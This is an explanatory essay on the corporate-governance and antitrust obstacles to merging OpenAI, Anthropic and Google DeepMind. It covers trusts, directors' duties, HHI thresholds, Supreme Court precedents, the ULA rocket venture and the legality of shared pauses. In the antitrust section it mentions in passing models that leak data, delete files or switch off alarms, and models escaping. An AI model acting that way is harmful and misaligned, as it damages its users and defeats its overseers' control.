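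Anthropic's trust is a body of up to five people, with no financial interest in the company, whose purpose is to keep it to its mission. A merger would need approval from both the directors the trust elects and the founders. If most of the co-founders can't agree, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares, as Lichtenberg explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). The founders' control ends if fewer than three of them remain in their holding company for 90 days.

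The trust's side of this arrangement may be weaker than it looks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. He also thinks it resembles a good governance body more than an AI safety one. The four current trustees are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. According to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the trust had filled only three of its four seats on the seven-seat board in early October, and the chief executive, Amodei, could break a tie. If the trust's three directors had opposed a merger and the other three had supported it, Amodei would have had the deciding vote.

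Amazon owns 14.6 per cent of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4 per cent, all in Class N shares, so they could not vote a merger down. But they could make it very expensive, because they supply the computing power Anthropic depends on. Cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft also brought in about 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 (Lichtenberg, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, 2026). Anthropic warns investors that these partners are also competitors and that it may be unable to prevent the resulting conflicts of interest. If Google DeepMind were part of the merger, Google would own one of the labs, part of another, and many of the chips they used.

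### What Alphabet would have to give up

Google DeepMind has no shareholders or independent board of its own, so Alphabet, not Hassabis, would decide whether it merged. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of Alphabet's votes. Delaware law requires a shareholder vote when a company sells all or nearly all of its assets, but DeepMind is only part of Alphabet, so Alphabet's board could probably approve the transfer without one.

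Alphabet could put DeepMind into the merged company in two ways. It could spin DeepMind off, giving up control of it and distributing the shares to Alphabet's own shareholders, who would then own part of the merged company directly. Or it could contribute DeepMind in exchange for shares in the merged company, which would make Alphabet one of the largest owners. OpenAI and Anthropic would have good reason to prefer the spin-off. Alphabet would probably prefer to contribute DeepMind, partly because of tax. If it spun DeepMind off as part of a plan to merge it, Alphabet would generally owe tax on DeepMind's rise in value unless Alphabet's shareholders ended up with more than half of the merged company.

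Separating DeepMind from Alphabet would be harder in practice than in law. Alphabet uses DeepMind's Gemini models in its search engine, phones, office software and cloud business, and DeepMind trains them on Alphabet's chips in Alphabet's data centres. Alphabet would want a long licence to the merged lab's models, perhaps on better terms than Microsoft's. DeepMind's founders spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, which would have been a much smaller separation, but Alphabet refused and the talks ended in 2021.

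### When a safer deal is worth less

Suppose a board has two offers for its company, one worth $100 a share and another, from a more careful lab, worth $80. The directors' duties depend on what kind of company they run.

At an ordinary Delaware company, directors must act carefully and loyally for the company and its shareholders. Courts seldom second-guess an informed decision by directors who have nothing personal to gain, but they are stricter when a board sells control of the whole company. Since a 1986 ruling about the cosmetics firm Revlon, directors making such a sale have had to seek the best price they can reasonably get. They could not take the $80 simply because it was better for the world. Alphabet's directors would have more freedom because they would be parting with a division rather than selling the whole company. They would still need to connect the decision to shareholders'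 interests, for example by arguing that an AI catastrophe would ruin Alphabet's other businesses.

OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors have to weigh more than the share price. Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors could therefore accept $80 for the safer merger. Delaware law protects them if they are well informed, have no conflict of interest and reach a decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgement could approve. But public benefit status seldom obliges them to choose the safer merger. The law does not fix how much weight each interest deserves, so it would equally protect a board that took the $100.

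OpenAI may be an exception, because its agreement with California bars its directors from considering investors' losses when they decide safety and security issues. If a merger counted as such an issue, they might have to accept a deal that Anthropic's directors could accept or refuse.

Only shareholders can sue over how a PBC's directors strike the balance, so members of the public could not use this law to challenge a board that sacrificed too much safety. Shareholders need to hold 2 per cent of the shares at a private company, or the lesser of 2 per cent and $2 million worth at a listed one. At the offer price, about 24,100 Anthropic shares would have been enough, whereas OpenAI's shareholders would need around $25 billion worth. The listing has therefore made it much easier for shareholders to challenge an Anthropic merger for sacrificing too much money.

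The directors also need to be free of conflicts, which may be difficult. Each of Anthropic's co-founders owned about 240 million ordinary shares when the company filed for its listing, worth almost $20 billion at $83 a share. A merger that cut the share price by 10 per cent would cost Dario and Daniela Amodei, who are both directors, about $2 billion each on paper. They and the other founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, so charities would bear most of that loss. A director who expected to run the merged company would have a personal reason to favour the merger.

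### Dividing the merged company

In a merger paid for in shares, each lab's owners would normally receive a stake in the new company in proportion to their lab's value. OpenAI raised $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) put Anthropic's value at $1.5 trillion. DeepMind has no market price, so the table uses three possible values for it.

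| Assumed value of DeepMind | OpenAI's owners | Anthropic's owners | Alphabet, for DeepMind | Alphabet, with its Anthropic shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **$0.5 trillion** | 38.5% | 46.2% | 15.4% | 19.9% |
| **$1 trillion** | 33.3% | 40.0% | 26.7% | 30.6% |
| **$2 trillion** | 26.3% | 31.6% | 42.1% | 45.2% |

The last column adds the $147 billion that Google's Anthropic shares were worth at the offer price, so those shares appear in two columns. The $147 billion is less than 13.4 per cent of $1.5 trillion because the percentage covers only existing shares, while the valuation presumably also counts notes and employee awards that could become shares.

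If DeepMind is worth $1 trillion, the merged company is worth $3.75 trillion and each percentage point of ownership is worth $37.5 billion. OpenAI had hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion in its last funding round (Ehsan, *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, 2026). If it insisted on that figure, its owners' share would rise from 33.3 to 35.9 per cent, which would take almost $100 billion from the other owners. Alphabet could argue for a much larger change, because nobody has bought or sold DeepMind at a price that includes Gemini's present business. If DeepMind were valued at about $2.5 trillion, Alphabet would own half of the merged company. A spin-off would escape the tax only if DeepMind were worth more than $2.75 trillion, the combined value of OpenAI and Anthropic.

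OpenAI and Anthropic disagree on how to count revenue, which any negotiator would use to check these values. 新智元's *奥特曼曝出SI三大终局* (2026), the article about Altman's talk that Sina republished, describes the dispute. When a customer buys a model through a cloud company, OpenAI records only its own share of the payment. It accuses Anthropic of recording the full amount, which makes the same sale look bigger. Anthropic replies that it follows standard accounting rules. Because so much of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces, the choice of method could change its price a great deal.

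The merged company would also take on each lab's debts and contracts. Ortutay reports that Anthropic has committed to spend $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure, including $70 billion in the next 12 months. By Mowshowitz's count it had $131 billion in hand before the offering, and the share sales added about $118 billion before fees. That would cover little more than a quarter of the total, so the rest has to come from future revenue or new investors.

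OpenAI's owners might reasonably ask for a larger share in return for taking on part of this burden. Anthropic must pay Google at least about $121 billion by 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. These contracts could also defeat the purpose of merging, because a lab that slowed down for safety would still owe the money while it had fewer new products to sell. Amazon and Google would have to agree to longer or smaller contracts, and each would worry that the merged lab would give future business to the other.

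Control would be harder still to divide, because the people who control the labs own little of them. Anthropic's seven co-founders have 50.1 per cent of its votes today, but in the $1 trillion case they would own less than 4 per cent of the merged company. The OpenAI Foundation now appoints OpenAI's whole board, but the stake of about 26 per cent it received in the 2025 restructuring would become less than 9 per cent, even if new shares had not diluted it since. Page and Brin are used to having the final say at Alphabet. The Foundation could not appoint every director of the merged company if Anthropic's trust elected most of them, so at least one of these groups would have to give up its power, and probably all would.

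They could create a new trust to control the merged lab, with trustees chosen jointly by the old groups and perhaps governments. That would fit the missions of OpenAI and Anthropic better than dividing votes by money, which would favour Alphabet. But Alphabet's shareholders, who never agreed to a public benefit mission, would then be putting hundreds of billions of dollars into a company they could not control.

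A joint venture would avoid some of this, because the companies would need to value only what each put in. But if OpenAI or Anthropic moved its model weights and most of its researchers into the venture, a court might treat this as a transfer of nearly all its assets, which would require a shareholder vote.

### The testing agreement that collapsed

OpenAI and Anthropic failed to complete a far smaller deal. After their joint tests in 2025, they negotiated a formal agreement to run safety tests on each other's models and got as far as drawing up contracts, but abandoned it for reasons that remain unknown. This is fairly weak evidence, because Ehsan's account relies on a summary of the reporting from the podcast The AI Daily Brief.

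Ehsan suggests several reasons why a lab's lawyers might have objected. Testers would learn where a competitor's model was strong and where its safeguards failed. They could also use its answers to train a cheaper imitation, which is known as distillation. And if a lab released a model that a rival had warned was dangerous, the warning could be used against the lab in court. Musk, who has proposed a similar scheme, said the liability in that case "would be enormous". He was arguing for testing, because the liability would make labs take warnings seriously, but it also gives a lab a reason not to sign.

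A completed merger would remove the worry about helping a competitor, because the testers and developers would work for the same company, but the labs would still face that worry during negotiations. Before signing, each lab would want to examine the others' unreleased models, security and safety records in more depth than a testing agreement would probably allow. If the talks then failed, as they did in 2023, the labs would go back to being competitors, but would know much more about one another's secrets.

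## How US merger law would judge the deal

If the boards and owners agreed to merge, the labs would still have to notify the federal government, wait while it reviewed the deal and probably defend it in court. Under the ordinary rules they would almost certainly lose, because a merger of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would raise market concentration far above the level at which the authorities presume harm. The Supreme Court has also rejected the kind of argument that matters most to the merger's supporters, that less competition would be safer. The labs' best hope would be for the government to choose not to stop them, as it did when two rocket makers combined in 2006.

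### Notification, and competing until the deal closes

The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976 makes companies report large deals to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice before closing them. Whiteford's *Amid the FTC's Normal Annual HSR Act Updating* puts the 2026 minimum deal size at $133.9 million and the highest filing fee at $2.46 million. If DeepMind were worth $1 trillion, this merger would be about 28,000 times the minimum. A joint venture would not avoid the review, because Hogan Lovells' *FTC announces 2026 thresholds for merger control filings under HSR Act* lists joint ventures and exclusive licences among the deals that companies may have to report.

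One of the two agencies then takes the case. The first waiting period is normally 30 days. If the agency has concerns, it sends a "second request" for documents and data, and the companies usually can't close until 30 days after they comply. The Justice Department recently began offering a narrower request to speed up some reviews, according to Law360's *Assessing DOJ Antitrust's New, Faster Merger Review Option*, but a merger of three leading competitors is unlikely to qualify. A full investigation of a disputed deal often takes about a year, and a court case adds several months.

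The labs would have to go on competing throughout that time. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, applies until closing because the companies are still separate. The HSR Act also forbids a buyer to take control of the other company before the waiting period ends. Taking control early is known as gun-jumping, and the penalty is more than $50,000 a day. In January 2025 three oil companies agreed to pay a record $5.6 million for gun-jumping, partly because the buyers had stopped the target company from drilling new wells while the government was still reviewing the deal. If OpenAI told Anthropic to cancel a training run the week after they signed, the agencies could treat it the same way.

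The companies could plan how to combine and let a small, separate team see sensitive information. Each lab could also slow down for its own reasons, as Anthropic did when Amodei delayed the training of its next model. But the labs could not slow down together merely because they expected to merge. This is a serious problem for a merger meant to end a race, because if the labs are right that they may soon automate AI research, they could have to keep competing for a year or more, through the most dangerous part of the race.

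### The legal test and the choice of market

Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids any acquisition whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". Because of the word "may", the government only has to show a reasonable probability of harm, not prove that prices would rise or research would slow. Showing this in one market is enough. The Department of Justice's *Overview* of the merger guidelines explains that the agencies weigh the risk a merger presents and do not try to calculate its exact effects.

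The two agencies issued those guidelines in 2023, under President Biden, and the Trump administration kept them. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told his staff in February 2025 that the guidelines would stay in effect, because businesses could not plan around guidelines that might disappear after every election. Global Legal Post's *United States* (2026) reported in July that they were still in use. The guidelines do not bind judges, but courts have often relied on them.

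Before anyone can measure concentration, they have to decide which products compete. The agencies often do this by imagining that one company sells every product in a proposed market. If that company could profitably raise prices by about 5 per cent, or make quality or innovation noticeably worse, the market is wide enough. If too many customers would leave, the agencies add the products those customers would switch to and repeat the test.

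Suppose that one company sold every frontier model and raised its prices by 5 per cent. A bank that used the models to write software might pay, because the extra programmers' time needed with a weaker model would cost more than the price rise. A shop that used them to answer emails might switch to a free open-weight model. Such switching might not make the merger legal, because under the Department of Justice's *Market Definition*, the agencies can define a market around customers like the bank if the merged company could identify them and charge them more.

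The labs would argue for the broadest possible market, including older models, Chinese models and systems that customers build for themselves. Courts are sometimes sympathetic to such arguments. McDermott's *Antitrust M&A Snapshot* (2026) describes several defeats for the FTC in late 2025, when judges rejected its narrow market definitions. But the agencies could point out that the labs themselves regularly distinguish frontier models from the rest, and that in July Hassabis proposed a formal boundary based on benchmark scores.

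Defining the market widely would also contradict the safety case for merging. The merged lab could slow down without being overtaken only if its remaining competitors were far behind. But to win in court, it would have to show that those competitors were close enough to keep its prices down and its products improving.

Even if the labs won that argument, the government could challenge the deal for reducing competition for workers, which the agencies also examine under the guidelines. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind bid against each other for a small number of leading researchers. A free Chinese model may be a substitute for Claude, but its availability does not give researchers in San Francisco another employer to choose from.

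### How concentrated the market would become

The agencies usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of each company's squared market share. Squaring gives large companies more weight. The index is close to zero in a market with many tiny companies and reaches 10,000 when one company has the whole market.

Take five labs with shares of 35, 25, 20, 10 and 10 per cent. Before a merger, the index is

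35² + 25² + 20² + 10² + 10² = 2,450.

If the three largest merge, the new company has 80 per cent, and the index becomes

80² + 10² + 10² = 6,600.

The merger would raise the index by 4,150 points. Under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, the agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves it above 1,800 or gives the merged company over 30 per cent of the market. This merger would meet both tests, with a rise more than 40 times the limit. Replacing the guidelines would make little difference, because even the more lenient 2010 version required an index above 2,500 and a rise of more than 200 (Congressional Research Service, 2024).

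The labs' actual market shares are hard to find. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* reports a survey by Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that owns part of OpenAI. The 100 executives surveyed, all at large companies, expected OpenAI to have 53 per cent of the business market in 2026, and Anthropic and Google 18 per cent each. Menlo Ventures (2025), an investor in Anthropic, put Anthropic first, with 32 per cent of business use in 2025, ahead of OpenAI with 25 per cent and Google with 20 per cent. Each investor's survey puts a company it has invested in first, but the surveys also measured different things, since Menlo Ventures counted usage rather than spending.

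The table compares these estimates with some hypothetical markets. In the two survey rows, the first two figures are minimums because the surveys leave part of the market unassigned, but this does not affect the rise.

| Market | Shares of the merging labs | HHI before | HHI after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Five labs, as in the example** | 35, 25 and 20% | 2,450 | 6,600 | 4,150 |
| **Business access, executives' forecast for 2026** | 53, 18 and 18% | 3,457 | 7,921 | 4,464 |
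| **Business access, Menlo Ventures' 2025 estimate** | 32, 25 and 20% | 2,131 | 6,011 | 3,880 |
| **Chatbots, if one is dominant and a single outsider has 10%** | 70, 15 and 5% | 5,250 | 8,200 | 2,950 |
| **Frontier models, if only these three labs count** | A third each | 3,333 | 10,000 | 6,667 |
| **Frontier models, if seven equal labs count** | A seventh each | 1,429 | 2,653 | 1,224 |

As the chatbot row shows, a market that one company already dominates is more concentrated to begin with, but the merger adds fewer points to the index because the companies joining the leader are small. Anthropic has since overtaken OpenAI in market value, which suggests that the 18 per cent in the executives' forecast is too low. If the three labs divided the same 89 per cent equally, the index would rise by about 5,280 points, so a more even split would make the deal look worse.

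Sales may be a poor guide for frontier models, because a lab can be at the frontier before it has many customers. The agencies may then count significant competitors instead of measuring shares. If they counted seven equal labs, which could be the three merging ones plus Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, the merger would still fail both tests. It would take ten equal labs for the merger to pass, with an index of 1,600 and a share of exactly 30 per cent. The choice of market can therefore greatly change how far the merger exceeds the thresholds, but the labs would need an implausibly wide market to avoid the presumption.

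### Trying to rebut the presumption

The labs could try to rebut the presumption by showing that the figures give a misleading picture of competition in a market that changes so quickly. By Menlo Ventures' count, OpenAI had half of the business market at the end of 2023 and had lost half of that share by 2025. A judge might well agree that today's shares are a poor forecast. But OpenAI lost much of its lead to Anthropic and Google, the companies it would be merging with, so the same figures are strong evidence of the competition that the merger would end.

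New labs might also replace the lost competition. The Department of Justice's *Rebuttal Evidence Showing That No Substantial Lessening of Competition Is Threatened* requires that new competition be likely, arrive quickly enough to prevent the harm, and at least match the scale and staying power of one of the merging companies. Thinking Machines Lab showed that a start-up can raise money quickly, but not that it can match a lab of OpenAI's size. Meta and xAI have the money to expand, which gives the labs a somewhat better argument. The agencies also check whether arguments about new competitors fit the reasons for the merger, and these would not fit at all, because the merger would not end the race if a strong new lab would soon appear.

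A company can also defend a merger by showing that one of the parties would otherwise fail. It must prove that the party will probably go out of business, has little or no prospect of reorganising in bankruptcy, and has no other available buyer. Losing money is not enough. Investors value OpenAI and Anthropic at more than $1 trillion each, so neither could use this defence now. Anthropic's spending commitments could endanger it if its revenue fell, but Amazon or Microsoft might still want to buy it. DeepMind is a division of a profitable company, and the agencies would suspect Alphabet of arranging the accounts to make it look weak.

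Efficiencies look more promising at first. The labs could save billions by training one frontier model instead of three. For the agencies to accept such savings, the labs would have to show that they:

- need the merger to achieve them, and could not do so by contract or by growing on their own;
- can verify them with evidence that does not depend on their own predictions;
- would pass on enough of the benefit, soon enough, to prevent the loss of competition;
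- would not gain them by imposing worse terms on suppliers or customers.

Training one model instead of three would conflict with the third condition, because the saving comes from removing two of the customers' choices. A merged company with 80 per cent of the market would also have little reason to pass on its savings. Under the guidelines, efficiencies cannot justify a merger that could create a monopoly unless they would prevent the monopoly from forming.

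### The argument that less competition is safer

Safety is the reason for the Demis plan, and two Supreme Court decisions make it difficult to use in court.

In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the Supreme Court blocked a merger of the second and third largest banks in Philadelphia, which together would have held at least 30 per cent of the local market. The modern presumption against mergers that greatly increase concentration comes from this opinion. The banks had argued that the combined bank could compete with New York's for large loans and would help the city's economy. The Court held that a merger which may substantially lessen competition cannot be saved by "some ultimate reckoning of social or economic debits and credits", because Congress had already decided to protect competition and judges had no authority to weigh it against other benefits.

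The labs would concede that customers might pay more and have fewer models to choose from, and would ask the judge to weigh this against a smaller chance of catastrophe.

*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is even closer to the safety argument. The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society claimed that price competition would tempt engineers to cut corners, and that bridges and buildings might collapse as a result. The Court did not dispute that bad engineering could kill people, but it called the defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because companies cannot justify restraining competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. The argument for merging the AI labs is very nearly the same, with labs in place of engineers and models in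 place of bridges.

The engineers' case was about an agreement under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, not a merger under Section 7 of the Clayton Act, and a collapsing bridge is a much smaller danger than human extinction. But neither difference gives a judge an obvious legal reason to decide the other way. The Supreme Court has not decided the merits of a merger case since 1975, as the Congressional Research Service notes, so the present justices might approach one differently. They have shown no sign of abandoning the engineers' decision, though, and the Court relied on it in 2021 when it ruled unanimously against limits on education-related benefits for college athletes.

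The labs' best reply would be to argue that the merger would improve their products, rather than that competition is dangerous. In the engineers' case, the Court accepted that professional rules could be lawful if they promoted competition. Businesses want models that do not leak their data, delete their files or switch off their alarms. If three safety teams could build such models much sooner by working together, safety would be a form of quality that customers were already paying for. The collapse of the testing agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic would be some evidence that ordinary contracts could not achieve the same result.

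This version has a better chance, but it leaves out most of what the merger's supporters care about. The agencies do not count benefits outside the market where competition would suffer, and nearly everyone who would benefit from avoiding a catastrophe is outside that market. The government could also argue that outside testing, a standards body or new safety laws would improve the models without leaving customers with one main supplier.

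A bolder reply is that a catastrophe would destroy the market, so preventing one would protect future competition. This argument at least uses the terms of Section 7, which concerns how a merger may affect competition later. But it would be hard to prove. Estimates of the risk differ widely, so a judge would have to choose one and decide how much the merger would reduce the risk, relying largely on evidence from the companies that wanted to merge. The argument might succeed if the danger became much easier to demonstrate, but by then the government would probably have acted without waiting for a court.

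### National security and the rocket makers

A government agency has more freedom than a judge, because it can decide not to bring a case. The nearest precedent is United Launch Alliance (ULA), a joint venture that combined the rocket businesses of Boeing and Lockheed Martin, which were the only two companies able to launch the US government's medium and heavy satellites.

In *Proposed Joint Venture Between The Boeing Company and Lockheed Martin Corporation*, a letter from FTC staff to the Defense Department, Moiseyev (2006) wrote that the venture "unambiguously will create a monopoly" and would probably violate Section 7 unless other public interests outweighed the harm. The companies expected to save the government about $150 million a year, but Moiseyev answered that, without a competitor, they would have little reason to pass most of that on.

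Six weeks later the Department of Defense (2006) agreed that the savings could not justify the loss of competition, but supported the venture anyway. It told the FTC that the national security benefits would "clearly outweigh" the harm, even on the most pessimistic view. The military depended on satellites and needed two different kinds of rocket, so that it could use one if the other failed. After a failure, a rocket had typically been out of use for seven months, and once for 23. ULA would keep both kinds, Lockheed Martin's Atlas V and Boeing's Delta IV, but a single team would build and launch them. The department expected that team to become more reliable because it would practice more often. It also mentioned a faulty battery in the Delta IV, which Boeing had fixed by using Lockheed Martin's batteries, but only after the companies spent more than two months settling the contract.

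In October the FTC voted 5–0 to let the venture go ahead under a consent order, a settlement with binding conditions. ULA had to work with every maker of government satellites on equal terms. Boeing and Lockheed Martin had to consider other launch companies fairly when they sold the government satellites to be delivered in orbit. All three had to protect confidential information from competitors. The order did not restore competition between the two rocket makers, because the FTC accepted the Defense Department's judgement that the security benefits outweighed the loss of competition.

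An AI merger could follow the same route. The Defense Department or another security agency would tell the FTC or the Justice Department that a joint lab was essential, perhaps to keep model weights from being stolen or to prevent models from escaping. Under similar conditions, the merged lab might have to sell its models on equal terms to companies that competed with Alphabet or Microsoft, and keep those customers' data from its owners. As with the rocket makers, these conditions would limit the side effects of a monopoly without restoring competition.

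But in 2006 the government was the main customer for these launches, so the Defense Department could judge whether it was willing to pay more for reliability. No agency can make that choice so easily for the hundreds of millions of people and businesses that use the labs' models. The rocket makers had also lost most of their commercial business, and the department doubted that two separate workforces could stay experienced with so few launches. The AI labs, by contrast, have plenty of customers and can each attract enormous investment.

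The two mergers differ most in the kind of safety they offer. ULA promised to keep two independent designs, the backup that the military had insisted on. An AI merger that saved money by training one family of models would remove that kind of backup. The labs could promise to maintain separate families, but they would then give up much of the saving.

The department does not support every merger of its suppliers, either. In the same letter, it said it had opposed General Dynamics' 2001 attempt to buy Newport News Shipbuilding, a deal that would have created a monopoly in nuclear-powered ships. That deal, too, promised to combine workers and expertise, but the department saw no security benefit large enough to justify it. In AI, it has so far chosen to have several suppliers, awarding contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in the summer of 2025.

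ULA also shows how long the effects of an approval can last. SpaceX, then a small company hoping to compete with ULA, objected in its *Comments of Space Exploration Technologies Corp* (2006). The Air Force did not certify SpaceX to launch its most important satellites until 2015, almost nine years later. SpaceX then became ULA's strongest competitor, and in 2025 it won more than half of the missions in the military's main launch programme. Nine years of a rocket monopoly were expensive but tolerable, whereas a single AI developer might become impossible for anyone to challenge in much less time.

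### What conditions could fix

Companies can often save a merger by selling the parts of their businesses that compete with each other. The Trump administration accepts such settlements more readily than its predecessor did. In December 2025, the Justice Department let the energy company Constellation buy its rival Calpine after they agreed to sell six power plants. According to Global Legal Post, FTC commissioner Mark Meador thinks that in such settlements companies should, with extremely rare exceptions, sell complete businesses that can survive on their own.

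A sale like this would defeat the labs' purpose in merging. To restore competition, the agencies would have to make the merged company give up a frontier lab, and the lab's new owner would then have strong reason to race the merged company. Selling smaller businesses, such as a coding product, would not replace a lost developer of frontier models.

The alternative is to let the companies combine and regulate their behaviour. The companies could promise to cap prices, supply competitors or keep their research teams separate. Regulators generally dislike such promises because someone has to watch the company for years, and Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) notes that the agencies have mostly called them ineffective. But in 2025 the FTC let the advertising group Omnicom buy its competitor Interpublic on the condition that Omnicom not coordinate with others to withhold advertising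 from publishers because of their politics.

Unlike a power plant, an AI model can be copied, so if a court later ordered the merged lab to separate, each new company could start with the same weights. The companies would still have to divide the researchers and chips, and the breakup would come after years in which the labs had stopped competing. An agreement made before the merger on how to separate would not satisfy Section 7 while the labs remained together.

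### Who else could sue

The White House would have great influence over the federal decision. The Justice Department has always answered to the president, and Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities* reports that a recent Supreme Court decision has left the FTC just as dependent on him. Neither agency would be likely to fight a merger the president wanted. If he opposed it, the companies would have to persuade a judge, because the FTC now brings all its merger challenges in federal court, as Law360's *FTC's Ferguson* reports.

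The president's approval would not bind the states, which can sue under the same federal law. In *California v. American Stores* (1990), the Supreme Court allowed California to seek the break-up of a supermarket merger that the FTC had approved with conditions. States have recently become more willing to act alone. Eight of them sued to block the broadcaster Nexstar's $6.2 billion purchase of Tegna, even though the Justice Department had approved it and President Trump had endorsed it, according to McDermott's *US M&A activity*. Law360's *Monthly Merger Review Snapshot* reports that states also challenged Paramount's planned $110 billion purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery and later settled.

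California would be the most important state for the labs. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters there, the state has just adopted its own merger notification law, and its attorney general is suing OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. He has a separate say over any deal that would end the OpenAI Foundation's control. The labs would probably need to reach an understanding with him before signing.

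Private companies and individuals can also sue, but only if the loss of competition itself threatens to harm them. Meta could not sue simply because the merged lab would be a stronger competitor. If that lab raised its prices, Meta might even gain customers. Meta would need to show something more, such as a plan to cut it off from chips. A software company that buys models from all three labs would have a better case, since it could no longer use one lab's offer to negotiate with another. DirecTV, a customer that pays broadcasters to carry their channels, won a court order temporarily stopping Nexstar and Tegna from combining their operations.

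Foreign authorities could also still review the merger after an American approval. In the US, the labs could try to settle with each state, but they could not settle in advance with every customer. They would need an act of Congress to be sure that nobody could use US antitrust law to undo the merger.

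## Cooperation short of a merger and the fight over an antitrust exemption

In the autumn of 2026, the AI companies and their critics argued about an antitrust exemption for labs that discuss safety, pool research or agree to slow down without merging. Section 1 of the Sherman Act governs such arrangements, and in one respect it is harsher than merger law. OpenAI and Anthropic might be committing a crime if they agreed to train models more slowly, even though a company formed by merging them with the government's approval could train as slowly as it liked.

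### When separate labs have an agreement

Section 1 applies only if at least two independent companies have agreed on something. When Anthropic delayed training its next model in November, it broke no antitrust law if it decided alone, however much the delay suited OpenAI. An agreement need not be written. A court can infer one from private conversations, an exchange of promises, or conduct that would make no commercial sense for a company acting alone.

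In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest a real agreement, not just similar behaviour, because companies in a small industry watch each other and often make the same choice independently. A lab might slow down simply because its competitors already have and it no longer fears losing customers to them.

An offer to collude that nobody accepts falls outside Section 1, but the FTC can treat it as unfair competition under a different law. In 2006 it settled such a case with Valassis, a printer of newspaper advertising inserts, whose chief executive had used a call with investors to signal how a price war with its main competitor could end. A lab's chief executive who publicly invited competitors to slow down could face a similar risk. Customers can't sue under that law, so they would have to sue under Section 1 and show that somebody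 accepted the offer.

### How courts would judge each kind of cooperation

Agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output are usually illegal *per se*, meaning courts condemn them without considering the companies' reasons. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason (Felstead 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can answer that it also helps competition, for example by creating a better product. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

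Defendants win most cases under the rule of reason. In a per se case, they usually lose once the plaintiff proves the agreement, and the Justice Department can prosecute the people responsible, who face up to ten years in prison.

A joint research body would normally come under the rule of reason because it creates something new. In *Texaco v. Dagher* (2006), the Supreme Court took a similar view of a company that Texaco and Shell had formed by combining their refining and petrol sales in the western United States. The Court held that the joint company did not commit a per se offence by setting its own prices. By the same reasoning, a joint lab could probably decide when to release its own models.

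The labs would take a bigger risk if they also promised not to train frontier models outside the joint lab. A court would ask whether the venture reasonably needed that promise. The labs could make a respectable argument that members would otherwise save their best ideas for their own models. They would do much worse if they admitted that the purpose was to end a dangerous race, since the Supreme Court rejected that kind of defence in the engineers' case.

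Companies can also use joint research to hold back technology. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American car makers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay the equipment, so that no company would install it before the others. The companies settled without admitting guilt. An AI venture that deliberately slowed research would invite the same accusation, even if its motive were much better.

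The venture would also have to decide whom to exclude. Writing on the University of Chicago's ProMarket site in 2026, Madhavi Singh raised this problem over Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave more than 40 companies early access to its Claude Mythos model to find and fix security flaws. Google was a member, but many companies that compete with its products were not. Singh warned that a court could treat the arrangement as a group refusal to deal with outsiders, and that members might share more information than security required. Glasswing had a narrow purpose, whereas a joint lab that kept the world's best general-purpose model for its owners would disadvantage outsiders in almost every business.

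A shared pause is the form of cooperation with the most antitrust risk. Anthropic's research institute wrote in 2026 that the company would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, replied that a shared pause would be an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. A court might therefore treat it as a restriction of output and hold it illegal per se.

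Felstead compares several designs by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. In each, a lab stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and the other labs stop work on similar models. The legal risk is low if every lab decides for itself and high if the labs sign a contract with each other. They could reduce the risk by each signing a separate contract with the same auditor, but one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's work. Felstead's main point is that an effective pause needs commitments, notifications, checks and penalties, and these would also prove that the labs had an agreement.

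Judges sometimes hesitate to apply the per se rule to an arrangement they have little experience with, so a pause might be judged under the rule of reason instead. The labs would then have to show that the pause helped competition, which is difficult because its purpose is to have them compete less.

Under its stop-and-assist clause, OpenAI could stop on its own, and stopping would be lawful if nobody else had agreed to it. In his 2025 paper, Felstead finds the legal problem in the assistance, because the other project would have to accept it. The terms of the assistance would matter a great deal. In *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990), a bar-exam course provider had withdrawn from Georgia and licensed its materials to its competitor there in return for a share of the revenue. The price of the course rose from $150 to more than $400, and the Supreme Court held the agreement unlawful on its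 face.

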